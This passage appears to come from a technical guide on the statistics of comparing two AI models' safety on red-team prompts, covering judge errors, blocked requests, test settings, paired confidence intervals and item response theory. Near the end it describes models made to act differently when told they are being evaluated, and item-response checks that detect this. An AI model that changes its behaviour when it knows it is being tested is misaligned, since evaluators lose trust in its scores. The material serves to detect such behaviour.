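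Collecting more prompts raises the limit, from 1.58 to about 2.5 with 300 pairs against A and 100 against B. At this 3-to-1 split the limit can never reach 3, because selection with a Γ of 3 would produce the split by itself. Wilson (2026), in *Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes*, calls this ceiling the design sensitivity, the amount of hidden bias beyond which no sample size allows a rejection. He compares its role in observational studies to that of a power calculation in an experiment.

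Γ can describe either the worst bias in any pair or the average bias over all pairs, and the difference matters for red-team prompts. Suppose A has a 50% chance of failing on one prompt and B has a 10% chance. If exactly one of them fails, the odds that it is A are 9 to 1. If Γ had to bound the bias on every prompt, it would have to be at least 9, which would make almost any result inconclusive.

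*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that Rosenbaum's method works best for the sharp null hypothesis of no difference on any prompt. But once the models are run again on the selected prompts, the selection matters only if the models differ on individual prompts but are equally safe on average. The average is therefore the more useful measure. Hasegawa and Small prove that the binomial bound remains valid for yes-or-no outcomes when Γ describes the average bias.

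Their example is a study of 699 drivers in Toronto who had been in a collision. It compared each driver's phone use just before the crash with their use at an earlier time. Some drivers may use a mobile phone only in the car and may not have been driving at the earlier time, so for them the hidden bias is practically infinite. A limit on the average bias still makes sense in this case, although a limit on the worst-case bias would be useless.

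Like McNemar's test, the binomial bound is too optimistic when many prompts come from the same family. It also can't correct a comparison that counts A's original failures on the listed prompts. There can then be no discordant pair in which A passes and B fails, which corresponds to an infinite Γ, so learning anything from the list requires running A again.

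## Judge errors, blocked requests and test settings

Even when the prompts are chosen fairly and grouped into the right families, a small p-value shows only that the judge's marks differ between the two models. The judge may misread one model's responses more often, the software may count a server error as a refusal, or the prompt layout may suit one model better. Rejecting the hypothesis of equal marks is then correct, although the models may be equally safe.

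### How a judge can create a difference

Let α be a model's true unsafe rate. The judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of unsafe responses that it marks unsafe. Its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of safe responses that it wrongly marks unsafe. The unsafe rate that an evaluator can expect to observe is therefore

TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this formula to two models that both give unsafe responses to half the prompts. The judge is 80% accurate on each model, yet it is expected to label 46% of model A's responses and 60% of model B's as unsafe.

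The example's error rates follow from these figures. When α is 0.5, accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, so an accuracy of 0.8 means TPR − FPR is 0.6. The observed rate is the average of TPR and FPR, so TPR + FPR is 0.92 for A and 1.2 for B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected observed rate | 46% | 60% |

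The judge misses more of A's unsafe responses and wrongly flags more of B's safe ones. These errors offset each other in the accuracy figure, but both make B look less safe relative to A.

Testing more prompts makes the false finding look more certain. Suppose A and B are unsafe on exactly the same prompts and the judge errs independently on each response. With 50 prompts, a typical split of the discordant pairs is 12 to 5 against B, and McNemar's test gives p = 0.14. With 200 prompts, the split is about 47 to 19 and p is about 0.001. With 1,000, it is about 234 to 94 and p is below one in a trillion. The p-value falls because the standard error shrinks as prompts are added, while the 14-point gap that the judge's errors create stays the same.

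If the judge has the same TPR and FPR for both models, the expected observed gap is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, a true gap of 10 points appears as 8 points on average. Equal error rates therefore shrink the expected gap but don't create one when the models are equally safe.

When failures are rare, the judge's false alarms matter most, because nearly all the responses are safe. Suppose both models are unsafe on 2% of prompts and the judge catches 90% of those failures, but it wrongly flags 1% of A's safe responses and 3% of B's. On average, the judge would flag 2.8% of A's responses and 4.7% of B's, so B would appear about 70% worse.

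Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that, in practice, judges make more errors on some models than on others. Two judges often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Another group found that the observed unsafe rate fell as models wrote longer outputs, possibly because the judge's errors depend on length.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* describes a case where scoring errors produced most of an apparent effect. It examines whether a model's responses change when a server processes several requests together. At first, safety labels seemed to change 0.51% of the time, compared with 0.14% for labels of ordinary ability. On review, only 17 of 63 apparent safety changes were real, which lowered the estimated rate for safety labels to 0.16%.

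A crude judge can affect many findings at once. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a study of how test conditions change safety scores, found that a keyword-based refusal detector would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Gringras's earlier account, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026), reports that such detectors mistook long, explanatory refusals for partial compliance. A bug in the software that read multiple-choice answers also produced a false 48-point gap on one test. The scores looked normal, and only a manual comparison with the raw responses revealed the error.

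### Checking and correcting the judge

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model. To do this, an evaluator has people label a random sample of each model's responses, then calculates the judge's true and false positive rates against those labels.

In BioDisclose, two people labelled 250 responses from the five systems. The automatic judge flagged 91.1% of the responses they rated detailed or worse, and 85.4% of its flags at that level were correct. Zhu and colleagues report these figures only for all the systems together, so readers can't check whether the judge was harsher on one system than on the others. An even split would give only 50 labelled responses per system, too few to measure a small difference in error rates.

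If the evaluator knows both error rates, the first formula can be inverted to recover the true unsafe rate:

α = (observed rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

For A this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.6 = 0.5, and for B it gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.6 = 0.5. The false gap disappears.

But the correction adds a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the evaluator tests 1,000 prompts and estimates the error rates from 100 unsafe and 100 safe responses per model. If both models are unsafe on the same prompts, the 95% interval for the uncorrected gap is about 14 ± 3.4 points. Dividing by 0.6 widens the margin to 5.7 points, and uncertainty in the error rates widens it further, so the corrected gap is about 0 ± 14 points. Even with unlimited prompts, the margin would stay near 13 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

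The formula can also give impossible answers, such as a negative unsafe rate when the observed rate is 2% and the estimated FPR is 3%. If TPR and FPR are close together, dividing by the small difference between them magnifies every error. The correction also assumes that the error rates from the labelled sample apply to the whole test, which is wrong if people label mostly short responses and the judge makes more errors on long ones.

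Human labels can be wrong too. The two people who labelled BioDisclose responses agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.932 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1), but this doesn't show that their definition of harm was right. Chouldechova and colleagues caution that a judge's accuracy has no clear meaning until someone precisely defines what counts as unsafe.

Labelling only the discordant pairs saves work, because McNemar's test uses no others, but it can't find differences that the judge missed. If the judge marked both responses to a prompt safe when one was unsafe, nobody would review that prompt. Likewise, reviewing only the apparent changes in the server study would have left any missed changes undiscovered. Reviewers also need to label a random sample of the other pairs.

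### Hiding which model wrote the response

A judge who expects model B to be safer may mark its borderline responses as safe. To prevent this, the evaluator removes the models' names, mixes their responses together in random order, and has the same judge mark them all. Shuffling also protects against gradual changes in the judge's standards. If a person marks all of A's responses in the morning and all of B's in the afternoon, and becomes stricter over the day, the change looks like a difference between the models.

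A blinded judge can still be inaccurate. Gringras hid the test condition from the judge, but a response's style, length or way of refusing may still reveal which model wrote it. A language model may favour its own style without seeing any names, and blinding doesn't help a judge that struggles with long answers.

The order of the material within a judging prompt can also affect the judge's decision. Bounite and Iklassov asked seven language models whether to authorise 98 actions proposed by AI agents, presenting the same evidence in different orders. Six judges changed their decision on between 17% and 91% of the actions, and the seventh on 7%. When the researchers repeated an identical presentation, no judge changed its decision on more than about 4% of the actions. These judges were authorising actions rather than marking red-team responses, but an evaluator could easily run the same check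 on a safety judge.

Asking each judge three times, with the evidence in different random orders, and requiring all three answers to agree made the decisions much more consistent. It reduced the share of actions on which two separate evaluations contradicted each other from between 3% and 47%, depending on the judge, to between 0% and 2%. But the judges reached no decision on 5% to 65% of the actions, and the evaluator has to settle those cases another way. A judge can also give the same wrong answer all three times.

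### The error gap that would erase a result

Without enough human labels to correct the rates, an evaluator can ask how unequal the judge's errors would have to be to explain the result. For two equally safe models, the expected gap is

α·(difference in TPR) + (1 − α)·(difference in FPR).

This is a weighted average of the two differences, so if neither error rate differs by more than δ between the models, the judge's errors can create a gap of at most δ. In the earlier 200-prompt example, A's unsafe rate was 7 points higher than B's. Unequal errors could explain the whole gap only if TPR or FPR differed by at least 7 points. But the confidence interval began at 1.7 points, so a 2-point difference in both rates would be enough to make the evidence inconclusive.

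The same reasoning applies to BioDisclose, where the judge flagged 103 of GPT-5.6-Sol's responses and 44 of Claude Sonnet 5's as detailed or worse. If all 44 of Claude's flags were correct and the judge missed equally many failures by each system, 59 of GPT's 103 flags (57%) would have to be false alarms for the two systems to be equally safe. In the human-labelled sample, about 15% of flags were false alarms, so judge errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

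It could more easily explain the gap's statistical significance. The lower end of the confidence interval put Claude's advantage at 2.9 points, or 14 of the 480 prompts. If 15% of GPT's flags and none of Claude's were false alarms, removing those false alarms would bring zero into the interval. The separate error rates would show whether this is plausible.

Ruling out a small δ takes many labels. If the judge wrongly flags about 10% of safe responses, an evaluator needs nearly 800 labelled safe responses from each model to estimate the difference in FPR to within 3 percentage points. The bound covers only marking errors, not problems caused by unsuitable prompts or by responses that never reached the judge.

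### Blocked requests and failed runs

GPT-5.6-Sol's provider blocked 93 of the 480 BioDisclose requests before the model could give a normal response. The other four systems had no blocked requests. Zhu and colleagues counted the blocked requests as safe, which gives GPT-5.6-Sol a detailed-or-worse rate of 103/480, or 21.5%. Without the blocked requests, the rate is 103/387, or 26.6%.

The first figure is right for Zhu and colleagues' threat model, because an attacker gets no dangerous information from a blocked request. The second figure describes only the responses that got past the filter. It doesn't show how the model would behave without the filter, because the filter may have blocked the requests the model was most likely, or least likely, to answer.

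Without the filter, GPT's rate on the full list could have been anywhere from 21.5%, if the model had handled all 93 blocked requests safely, to 40.8% (196/480), if it had answered all of them in detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of 36.7% is within this range. GPT did better than Gemini as a deployed system, but the results can't show which would do better if GPT had no filter. Claude's rate of 9.2% is below GPT's entire range.

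A block counts as part of the system being tested if the attacker in the threat model would face it too. A buyer who will use the same service should count the provider's filter, but a company that plans to run the model on its own servers shouldn't count a filter it won't install. Errors caused by a badly formatted request, a crash or an overloaded server shouldn't count as blocks, because the attacker can correct the format or try again later.

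Some benchmarks don't distinguish rejected requests from safe responses. In Bounite and Iklassov's study, the software for Agent Security Bench sent two system messages in a row, a format that two of the models didn't accept. In four runs, the server rejected all 400 requests and the benchmark recorded an unsafe rate of 0%, although no request had reached a model.

A partial failure is harder to notice. Bounite and Iklassov tested a defence that puts markers around the user's task. Mistral Nemo 12B rejected between 64 and 71 of the 400 requests in each run because of their format with the defence, and 4 without it. The benchmark counted the rejected requests as failed attacks and gave almost the same unsafe rate with the defence (30.0%) as without it (30.5%). On the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the defence raised the unsafe rate from 30.3% to 35.6%.

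Bounite and Iklassov add a third verdict, "inconclusive", for runs that fail for reasons unrelated to the attack. Leaving out these cases gives a fair comparison only if they resemble the rest, so an evaluator should also report the lowest and highest possible unsafe rates. In one run with the defence, 120 of the 329 conclusive attacks succeeded. Over all 400 cases, the unsafe rate could be anywhere from 30.0%, if every inconclusive attack would have failed, to 47.8%, if every one would have succeeded.

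In a paired comparison, a few missing responses can decide the result. Suppose that B's server crashed on 8 of the 22 prompts that counted against A in the earlier 22-to-8 split, and the software marked B safe on those 8. Removing those pairs leaves a 14-to-8 split and raises the p-value from 0.016 to 0.29. The evaluator has to remove each of these prompts for both models, because dropping only B's result would leave the models with different lists of prompts.

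If an agent receives the request and does nothing, the result still counts as an observed case, but the inaction may not be the kind of safety the evaluator wants. In one run, the defence that wraps the task in a warning stopped 110 attacks on Mistral Nemo, but in 76 of those the agent used no tool. The share of cases in which the agent used any tool fell from 94.6% to 40.8%.

Bounite and Iklassov therefore recommend also reporting how often the agent acts and how often it is unsafe when it does. When Mistral Nemo used a tool, the defence reduced the unsafe rate from 32.8% to 11.9%, so it did more than stop the agent from acting. This comparison is still imperfect, because the cases in which the defended agent acts may be easier to handle safely.

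A judge can also leave some responses unmarked. Zhu and colleagues tried a safety-trained language model as an additional judge but didn't use it for their main results, because such a model may refuse to assess dangerous material. If it refuses more often when a response is harmful, excluding the unmarked responses makes the less safe model look safer than it is.

### When the settings decide the winner

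Evaluators also choose how to word the instructions, how to sample the responses and how to turn them into scores. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* recounts a 2024 exercise in which government institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore gave the same mathematics test to the same model and got different results. The institutes traced the differences to how their software extracted answers and to the maximum response length they set.

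Sampling settings have a similar effect in safety tests. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of Larsen's harmful prompts produced a refusal under some combinations of temperature and random seed and compliance under others.

In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined whether such choices can reverse a comparison between models. They tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks covering truthfulness, social bias, hate speech and excessive refusal. They varied the prompt template, the sampling method, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring rule. One scoring rule extracted an answer from the model's text, and the other picked the answer option the model gave the highest probability. Four of the benchmarks had 48 combinations of settings and the fifth had 12. They used the same 292 to 295 items from each benchmark for every model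 and combination.

On every benchmark, changing the test settings reversed the order of at least one pair of models. On XSTest, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests, all six possible rankings of the three models occurred, and five still occurred when Li and colleagues left out the less standard settings. They conclude in the conference abstract of *SafetyRepro* that a claim such as "model A is safer than model B" describes the models together with the test setup.

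Li and colleagues measure instability as the share of setting combinations that rank two models opposite to the majority. If A scores higher than B in 36 of 48 combinations and lower in 12, the share is 25%. The measure ignores the size of the gaps, so two nearly tied models can change places often without any gap being significant. The study covers only three fairly small models and no adversarial attacks, so it doesn't show how often comparisons on red-team prompts would reverse.

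The same nominal settings can produce different scores in different software. Li and colleagues ran Qwen 2.5 7B through three popular evaluation packages and got scores that differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ, a test of social bias. The packages scored different things, such as the probability of a full answer or of the letter beside it. If an evaluator takes model A's score from one package and model B's from another, the difference may come entirely from the software.

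Gringras tested six leading models on four benchmarks, first directly and then inside three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work over several steps or calls. He publicly registered his plan before the main experiment, which makes it harder to choose an analysis afterwards for its striking result. The October 2026 version of the study has 60,112 scored observations, down from 62,808 in the earlier account.

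Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than one point. The third, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends each part to the model in a separate call and combines the answers. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 8.1.

Much larger changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the average. One benchmark measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When tested directly, Claude Opus 4.6 gave non-sycophantic answers 49.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Llama 4. Under map-reduce, the rates on the same items were 32.2% and 29.8%, so Claude's lead shrank from 38 points to 2.4.

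Map-reduce often changed the question, because the separate calls usually didn't include the multiple-choice options. In another experiment with five models, Gringras compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions of the same items. The open-ended versions raised the safety score by 19.6 points on sycophancy and 4.8 on BBQ, but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 9.2. The earlier account put the BBQ gap at 16.2 points.

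In that account, lenient scoring couldn't explain the gaps because the open-ended format didn't raise scores on every test. This rules out a judge that is equally lenient on every test, but not one that is lenient on some and strict on others. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras now attributes the gaps to the measurement as a whole rather than to a change in the models' underlying safety.

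Gringras also built most of the evaluation software with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. He blinded and automated the scoring, and the map-reduce finding remained when he left Opus out. But small design choices could still have favoured Opus in ways that blinding can't detect, so he calls for another team to repeat the study with software built with a different model.

Giving both models the same settings avoids obvious unfairness, but the settings, such as the template, may still suit one model better. An evaluator interested in one product can use that product's settings and limit the conclusion to them. For a broader claim, the evaluator can choose a range of realistic settings in advance, test both models under each and report every difference. If A does worse than B under all 48 combinations, the finding is robust to those settings, but the 48 results together are still only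 one test of whether A would do worse on new prompts.

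## Confidence intervals and statistical models for the same data

A p-value doesn't show how much safer one model is than another. In the invented comparison of models A and B, only A's response was unsafe on 22 prompts, and only B's was unsafe on 8. McNemar's test uses only these 30 discordant pairs, so it gives p = 0.016 whether the full list has 200 prompts or 20,000. But A's unsafe rate is 7 percentage points higher than B's with 200 prompts and 0.07 points higher with 20,000, which is small enough that most buyers would ignore it.

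Confidence intervals and statistical models estimate the size of the difference in safety between the two AI models. They need more assumptions than the sign-flip test, and two methods can disagree about the same data because of those assumptions.

### Miller's paired interval

Miller calculates the standard error from the differences Dᵢ between the two models' results on each prompt:

SE = √( Σ(Dᵢ − D̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ),

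where D̄ is the average difference. For the 200-prompt table, the sum of squares is 30 − 14²/200 = 29.02, which gives the earlier standard error of 2.7 points and 95% interval (D̄ ± 1.96 × SE) of 1.7 to 12.3 points. The same formula works for severity grades and for averages over several responses.

A reader who doesn't have the results for each prompt can still calculate the paired standard error from the two models' separate standard errors and the correlation r between their scores:

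SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B.

Miller asks evaluators to publish the score difference, its standard error and the correlation for every pair of models. In his fictional example, one model leads by 2.5 points on a test with 5,000 questions and trails by 3.1 points on a test with 164. The confidence interval for the lead is 1.2 to 3.8 points, while the interval for the larger deficit runs from 7.2 points behind to 1.0 ahead, which includes zero.

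The interval assumes that the prompts are independent random draws from a much larger population, and that there are enough of them for the central limit theorem to apply. Under this theorem, the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution, which is where the 1.96 comes from.

### Separating prompt noise from response noise

Miller's standard error combines the noise from choosing prompts with the noise from sampling responses. If each model gives K responses to each of n prompts, the variance of the average difference is

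(V_prompt + V_response/K)/n.

V_prompt measures how much the models' true difference varies from prompt to prompt. V_response is the variance from sampling one response from each model, averaged over the prompts.

Wang measured both terms for more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests of correctness, and V_response was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half that from sampling answers. On HumanEval, averaging many answers reduced the gap that two typical models need for significance from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. Pairing cancels the difficulty that two models share but not their sampling noise, so V_prompt could still be larger than V_response for models with different safety training.

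Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove response noise. In a true-or-false version of his example with evenly spread difficulty, the variance from the questions is 1/12 and the variance from sampling is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so the sampling variance disappears, but the variance from the questions rises to 1/4. The total is therefore unchanged, and extra responses can no longer reduce it. Wang found a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Sampling noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise at 0.2, while the total hardly changed.

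Wang also suggests a way to estimate the variance of the paired difference when a paper publishes only each model's score, which is to use the variance of one model's results, because the two are often close. In the 200-prompt table, A's unsafe rate of 23% gives a standard error of √(0.23 × 0.77/200), or 3.0 points, which is close to the correct 2.7.

### When the list is short

Suppose two models answer the same 20 prompts. A fails on four that B passes, and B fails on none that A passes. Miller's formula gives a difference of 20 percentage points with an interval of 2 to 38, which excludes zero, but the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.125. The interval is too narrow because the normal distribution is a poor approximation with so few prompts.

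*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that this problem is common, because specialised tests often have only tens or hundreds of questions. The researchers simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For each size, they drew 100 sets of true success rates, generated 200 datasets from each set, and counted how often an interval contained the true value. For a single model and 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When two models answered the same questions, the paired and bootstrap intervals both contained the true value much less than 95% of the time on small tests.

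For a single model, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. If a model fails on 2 of 20 prompts, the usual interval runs from −3% to 23%, which includes impossible negative rates. The Wilson interval runs from 3% to 30%. It calculates the standard error from each candidate failure rate instead of the observed rate.

For two models on the same questions, they recommend a paired Bayesian interval. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which states how plausible each possible value is before anyone sees the data, and uses the data to update it. Their calculation has four steps:

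1. Draw 10,000 combinations of a success rate for A, a success rate for B and a correlation between the two models' results. The prior treats all success rates as equally plausible and favours positive correlations.
2. For each combination, calculate the probability of getting the observed paired table.
3. Draw a new sample from these combinations, choosing each one in proportion to that probability.
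4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences between the two rates.

This Bayesian interval had close to the intended coverage at every sample size, but the simulation favoured it because the true rates came from the prior it assumes. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the paired simulation with rates clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%. The Bayesian interval still approached 95% coverage at least as quickly as the usual one. The two intervals performed almost equally well when both models had the same true rate, and the Bayesian interval's advantage appeared as the gap between the true rates grew. So the usual interval's weakness may matter more for estimating the size of a real difference than for avoiding false positives.

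Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than their paper's title suggests. They accept that the usual intervals work well with thousands of questions, and they avoid naming a size at which the intervals become reliable. Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, and the objection has little force at that size. Both papers recommend error bars and paired comparisons, and neither favours the bootstrap for simple averages. Miller considers it unnecessary, and Bowyer and colleagues find that its intervals are too narrow on small tests.

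They disagree more about questions that come in groups. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated a single AI model on small tests of such questions, Miller's clustered standard error also gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group gave intervals with the right coverage.

### Turning the sign-flip test into an interval

An evaluator can also build a 95% confidence interval from the sign-flip test. To test whether the true difference is δ, the evaluator subtracts δ from every Dᵢ and runs the test on the shifted differences. The interval consists of every δ with a p-value above 0.05.

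The eight-prompt example with severity grades had differences of 2, 1, 1, 0, 3, −1, 1 and 2, which average 1.125. Here are the p-values for some possible values of δ.

| δ | −0.1 | 0 | 2 | 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.023 | 0.078 | 0.156 | 0.039 |

The interval runs from 0 to 2 grades. It must include zero because the original test was not significant. For the same data, Miller's formula gives an interval of 0.26 to 1.99, which excludes zero. This is another sign that eight prompts are too few for the normal approximation.

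The test of δ = 0 assumes only that the two models respond alike to each prompt. Testing any other δ requires the shifted differences to be symmetric around zero. The simplest way to justify this is to assume a constant effect, meaning that A's grade on every prompt is δ higher than it would be if A behaved like B. This can be a reasonable approximation for grades, especially grades averaged over several responses. The assumption fails at the ends of the scale, since A's grade can't exceed B's on a prompt where B already gets the highest grade.

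For safe-or-unsafe marks, assuming a constant effect makes little sense. Subtracting 0.07 turns differences of 1, 0 and −1 into 0.93, −0.07 and −1.07. Symmetry would require a shifted difference of −0.93 to be as common as one of 0.93, but −0.93 cannot occur. The resulting interval therefore has no exact coverage guarantee. With many prompts it is approximately right, because the sum of the shifted differences is close to normal. For the 200-prompt table, a normal approximation to the flips gives 1.7 to 12.3 points, the same as Miller's interval.

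### Modelling the odds of an unsafe response

Logistic models avoid this problem by working with odds, the chance of an unsafe response divided by the chance of a safe one. Odds can take any positive value, so multiplying them by a constant never produces an impossible probability. A mixed-effects logistic model for two models and several prompt families is

log odds of an unsafe response = μ + βM + uᵢ + v_f,

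where M is 1 for model A and 0 for model B. The term uᵢ is the difficulty of prompt i, and v_f is the difficulty that all the prompts in family f share. The analysis treats both as random draws from normal distributions and estimates how widely they vary. The model effect β is the logarithm of the odds ratio, so A's odds of an unsafe response are e^β times B's on the same prompt.

The family term is the same for both models, so it cancels when they are compared. It accounts for families that are hard for both models, but not for a family on which only A is weak. To allow for that, the evaluator has to add a term w_f × M, which lets the model effect vary between families. Without it, the analysis still treats related prompts as independent evidence about the difference between the models.

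Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, applied mixed models to data from 22 language models on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. According to NIST, which published the report, the estimates of accuracy across similar questions were close to simple averages, but the intervals were narrower. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, such as how difficulty is distributed, and evaluators can check only some of them.

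A mixed model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST describes two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On a task about the validity of logical arguments, the questions were more alike in difficulty and the answers were less consistent. More responses per prompt would therefore help more on the logic task.

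Conditional logistic regression estimates β without assuming anything about the distribution of difficulty. Let p and q be A's and B's chances of an unsafe response to a prompt. If exactly one of them fails, the odds that it is A are

p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)),

which is the odds ratio e^β. The prompt's difficulty has cancelled out. The best estimate of the odds ratio is therefore b/c, which is 22/8 = 2.75 in the 200-prompt table, and McNemar's test is the test of whether it equals 1.

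The standard error of log(b/c) is roughly √(1/b + 1/c), or 0.41 here, which gives a 95% interval of 1.2 to 6.2 for the odds ratio. An exact interval for the share of discordant pairs that go against A contains every value a binomial test would not reject. It runs from 54% to 88%, which converts to an interval of 1.2 to 7.1 for the odds ratio.

A mixed model with no family terms also gives 2.75 for this table. It has three unknowns (the average difficulty, the spread of difficulty and the model effect), and the table has three counts that can vary once n is fixed, so the mixed model can fit the table exactly whenever the two AI models tend to fail on the same prompts.

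### When odds and rates tell different stories

Suppose the evaluator adds 1,800 prompts that both models refuse to the original 200. The odds ratio remains 2.75 because b and c haven't changed, but the difference in unsafe rates falls from 7 percentage points to 0.7. An odds ratio alone can therefore make a rare problem look large.

The same odds ratio can also correspond to a small or a large difference in failure rates. If B fails 1% of the time on a prompt, an odds ratio of 2.75 means that A fails 2.7% of the time. If B fails 50% of the time, the same odds ratio means that A fails 73% of the time. The difference in rates is usually the better guide to how many more unsafe responses users will see. An odds ratio can be more useful for comparing results from an easy list of prompts and a hard one, if it is similar on both.

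The two measures can rank the models in opposite orders. Suppose that A has a 3% chance of giving an unsafe response on half the prompts and a 50% chance on the other half, while B's chances are 1% and 60%. A's average unsafe rate is 4 points lower than B's. But the odds ratio is about 3.06 on the first half and 0.67 on the second, and the average of their logarithms corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.43, which makes A look worse. A mixed model in which the model effect varies between prompts or families estimates this kind of average. The ratio b/c can't reverse the ranking in this way, because b is larger than c whenever A has more unsafe responses in total.

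### Item response theory

Psychologists developed item response theory to analyse exams, in which some questions separate strong candidates from weak ones better than others do. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues applied it to eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026). They tested 192 chat models on up to 5,255 prompts, with one response per prompt at temperature 0.

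For each benchmark, they fitted the model

log odds of the desired response = aⱼ(θ − bⱼ),

where θ is the language model's ability, bⱼ is the difficulty of prompt j, and aⱼ is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the prompt separates models of different ability. If aⱼ were the same for every prompt, this would be much like the mixed logistic model, with a constant odds ratio between any two language models. But Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks, and aⱼ varied roughly tenfold within each one.

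This is evidence against the constant odds ratio that conditional logistic regression assumes. If the odds ratio between two models is 2.75 on one prompt, it is 7.6 (2.75²) on a prompt with twice the discrimination and 1.7 (√2.75) on a prompt with half the discrimination. The ratio b/c is then a kind of average of the odds ratios across prompts. McNemar's test is still valid, because the odds ratio is 1 on every prompt when the two models are equally safe.

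Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also asked whether the benchmarks measure one kind of safety. They used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data to look for a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations between scores. One trait explained 47% of the variance between models, and three explained 77%. They called the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They caution that these names are labels for patterns in the data, and that they couldn't clearly decide between two traits and three. The correlation between refusal strictness and truthfulness was only 0.01.

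Models score well on OR-Bench-Hard by answering harmless requests that look harmful, and on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench by refusing harmful requests. Models that did well on OR-Bench-Hard tended to do badly on the other two, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Whether B is safer than A "overall" therefore depends on how the evaluator weights the benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) likewise treats safety benchmarks as measures of different harms rather than of a single ability.

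The fitted models can also make tests shorter. An adaptive test chooses each prompt based on the AI model's earlier results, avoiding prompts that are far too easy or too hard. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, estimates of the full score from ten adaptive prompts had 18% to 34% less error than estimates from ten random ones. But with 50 prompts, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

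Short tests are better at ranking a wide range of models than at comparing two similar ones. Estimates of TruthfulQA scores from a fixed set of 25 prompts had a typical error of about 5 points, so they couldn't reliably separate two models 3 points apart. Wang is more sceptical, arguing that no small set of questions can give a reliable signal when responses to the same question vary a lot.

Item response models can also reveal signs that an AI model behaved differently because it was being tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told AI models they were being evaluated and instructed them to be as cautious as possible, either on every prompt or only on some. A model that is cautious on only some prompts may pass hard ones while failing easy ones. A check for such patterns detected at least 80% of these cases under each version of the instructions, with a false positive rate of 10%. It detected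 only 35% of the models that were cautious on every prompt, because their results looked like those of a stricter model. Comparing these models with their own earlier results detected 84% of them. The models were following instructions, so a model trained to hide its behaviour might be harder to detect.

### One table, three methods

The table below gives three analyses of the 200 prompts. The Bayesian analysis uses a simpler model than Bowyer and colleagues' paired method. Its prior treats every way of dividing the prompts among the four groups of the paired table as equally plausible, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary prompt to each group.

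| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Main assumption, besides independent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller's paired interval | 7.0 points | 1.7 to 12.3 points | Enough prompts for a normal approximation |
| Conditional logistic regression | Odds ratio of 2.75 | 1.2 to 6.2 | The same odds ratio on every prompt |
| Bayesian model of the table | 6.9 points | 1.6 to 12.3 points | The prior |

A is less safe by all three methods, and all three intervals exclude "no difference". The Bayesian interval is almost the same as Miller's because the prior counts for only four imaginary prompts, while the data contain 200 real ones.

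The odds ratio of 2.75 compares the models on the same prompt. The unsafe rates of 23% and 16% give an odds ratio of only 1.57 because they compare the models' odds over the whole list. When prompts vary in difficulty, the odds ratio for the whole list is closer to 1 than the odds ratio for a single prompt, even if the single-prompt ratio is the same for every prompt. Both figures are valid, but a report should specify which one it uses.

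The methods disagree more on the list of 20 prompts with a 4-to-0 split. Miller's interval is 2 to 38 points, but it relies on a normal approximation that doesn't hold here. Conditional logistic regression estimates an infinite odds ratio because c is zero, and it cannot rule out an enormous one. The Bayesian interval is about −1 to 36 points, which includes zero, with a 97% probability that A's rate is higher. The four imaginary prompts now noticeably affect the Bayesian result.

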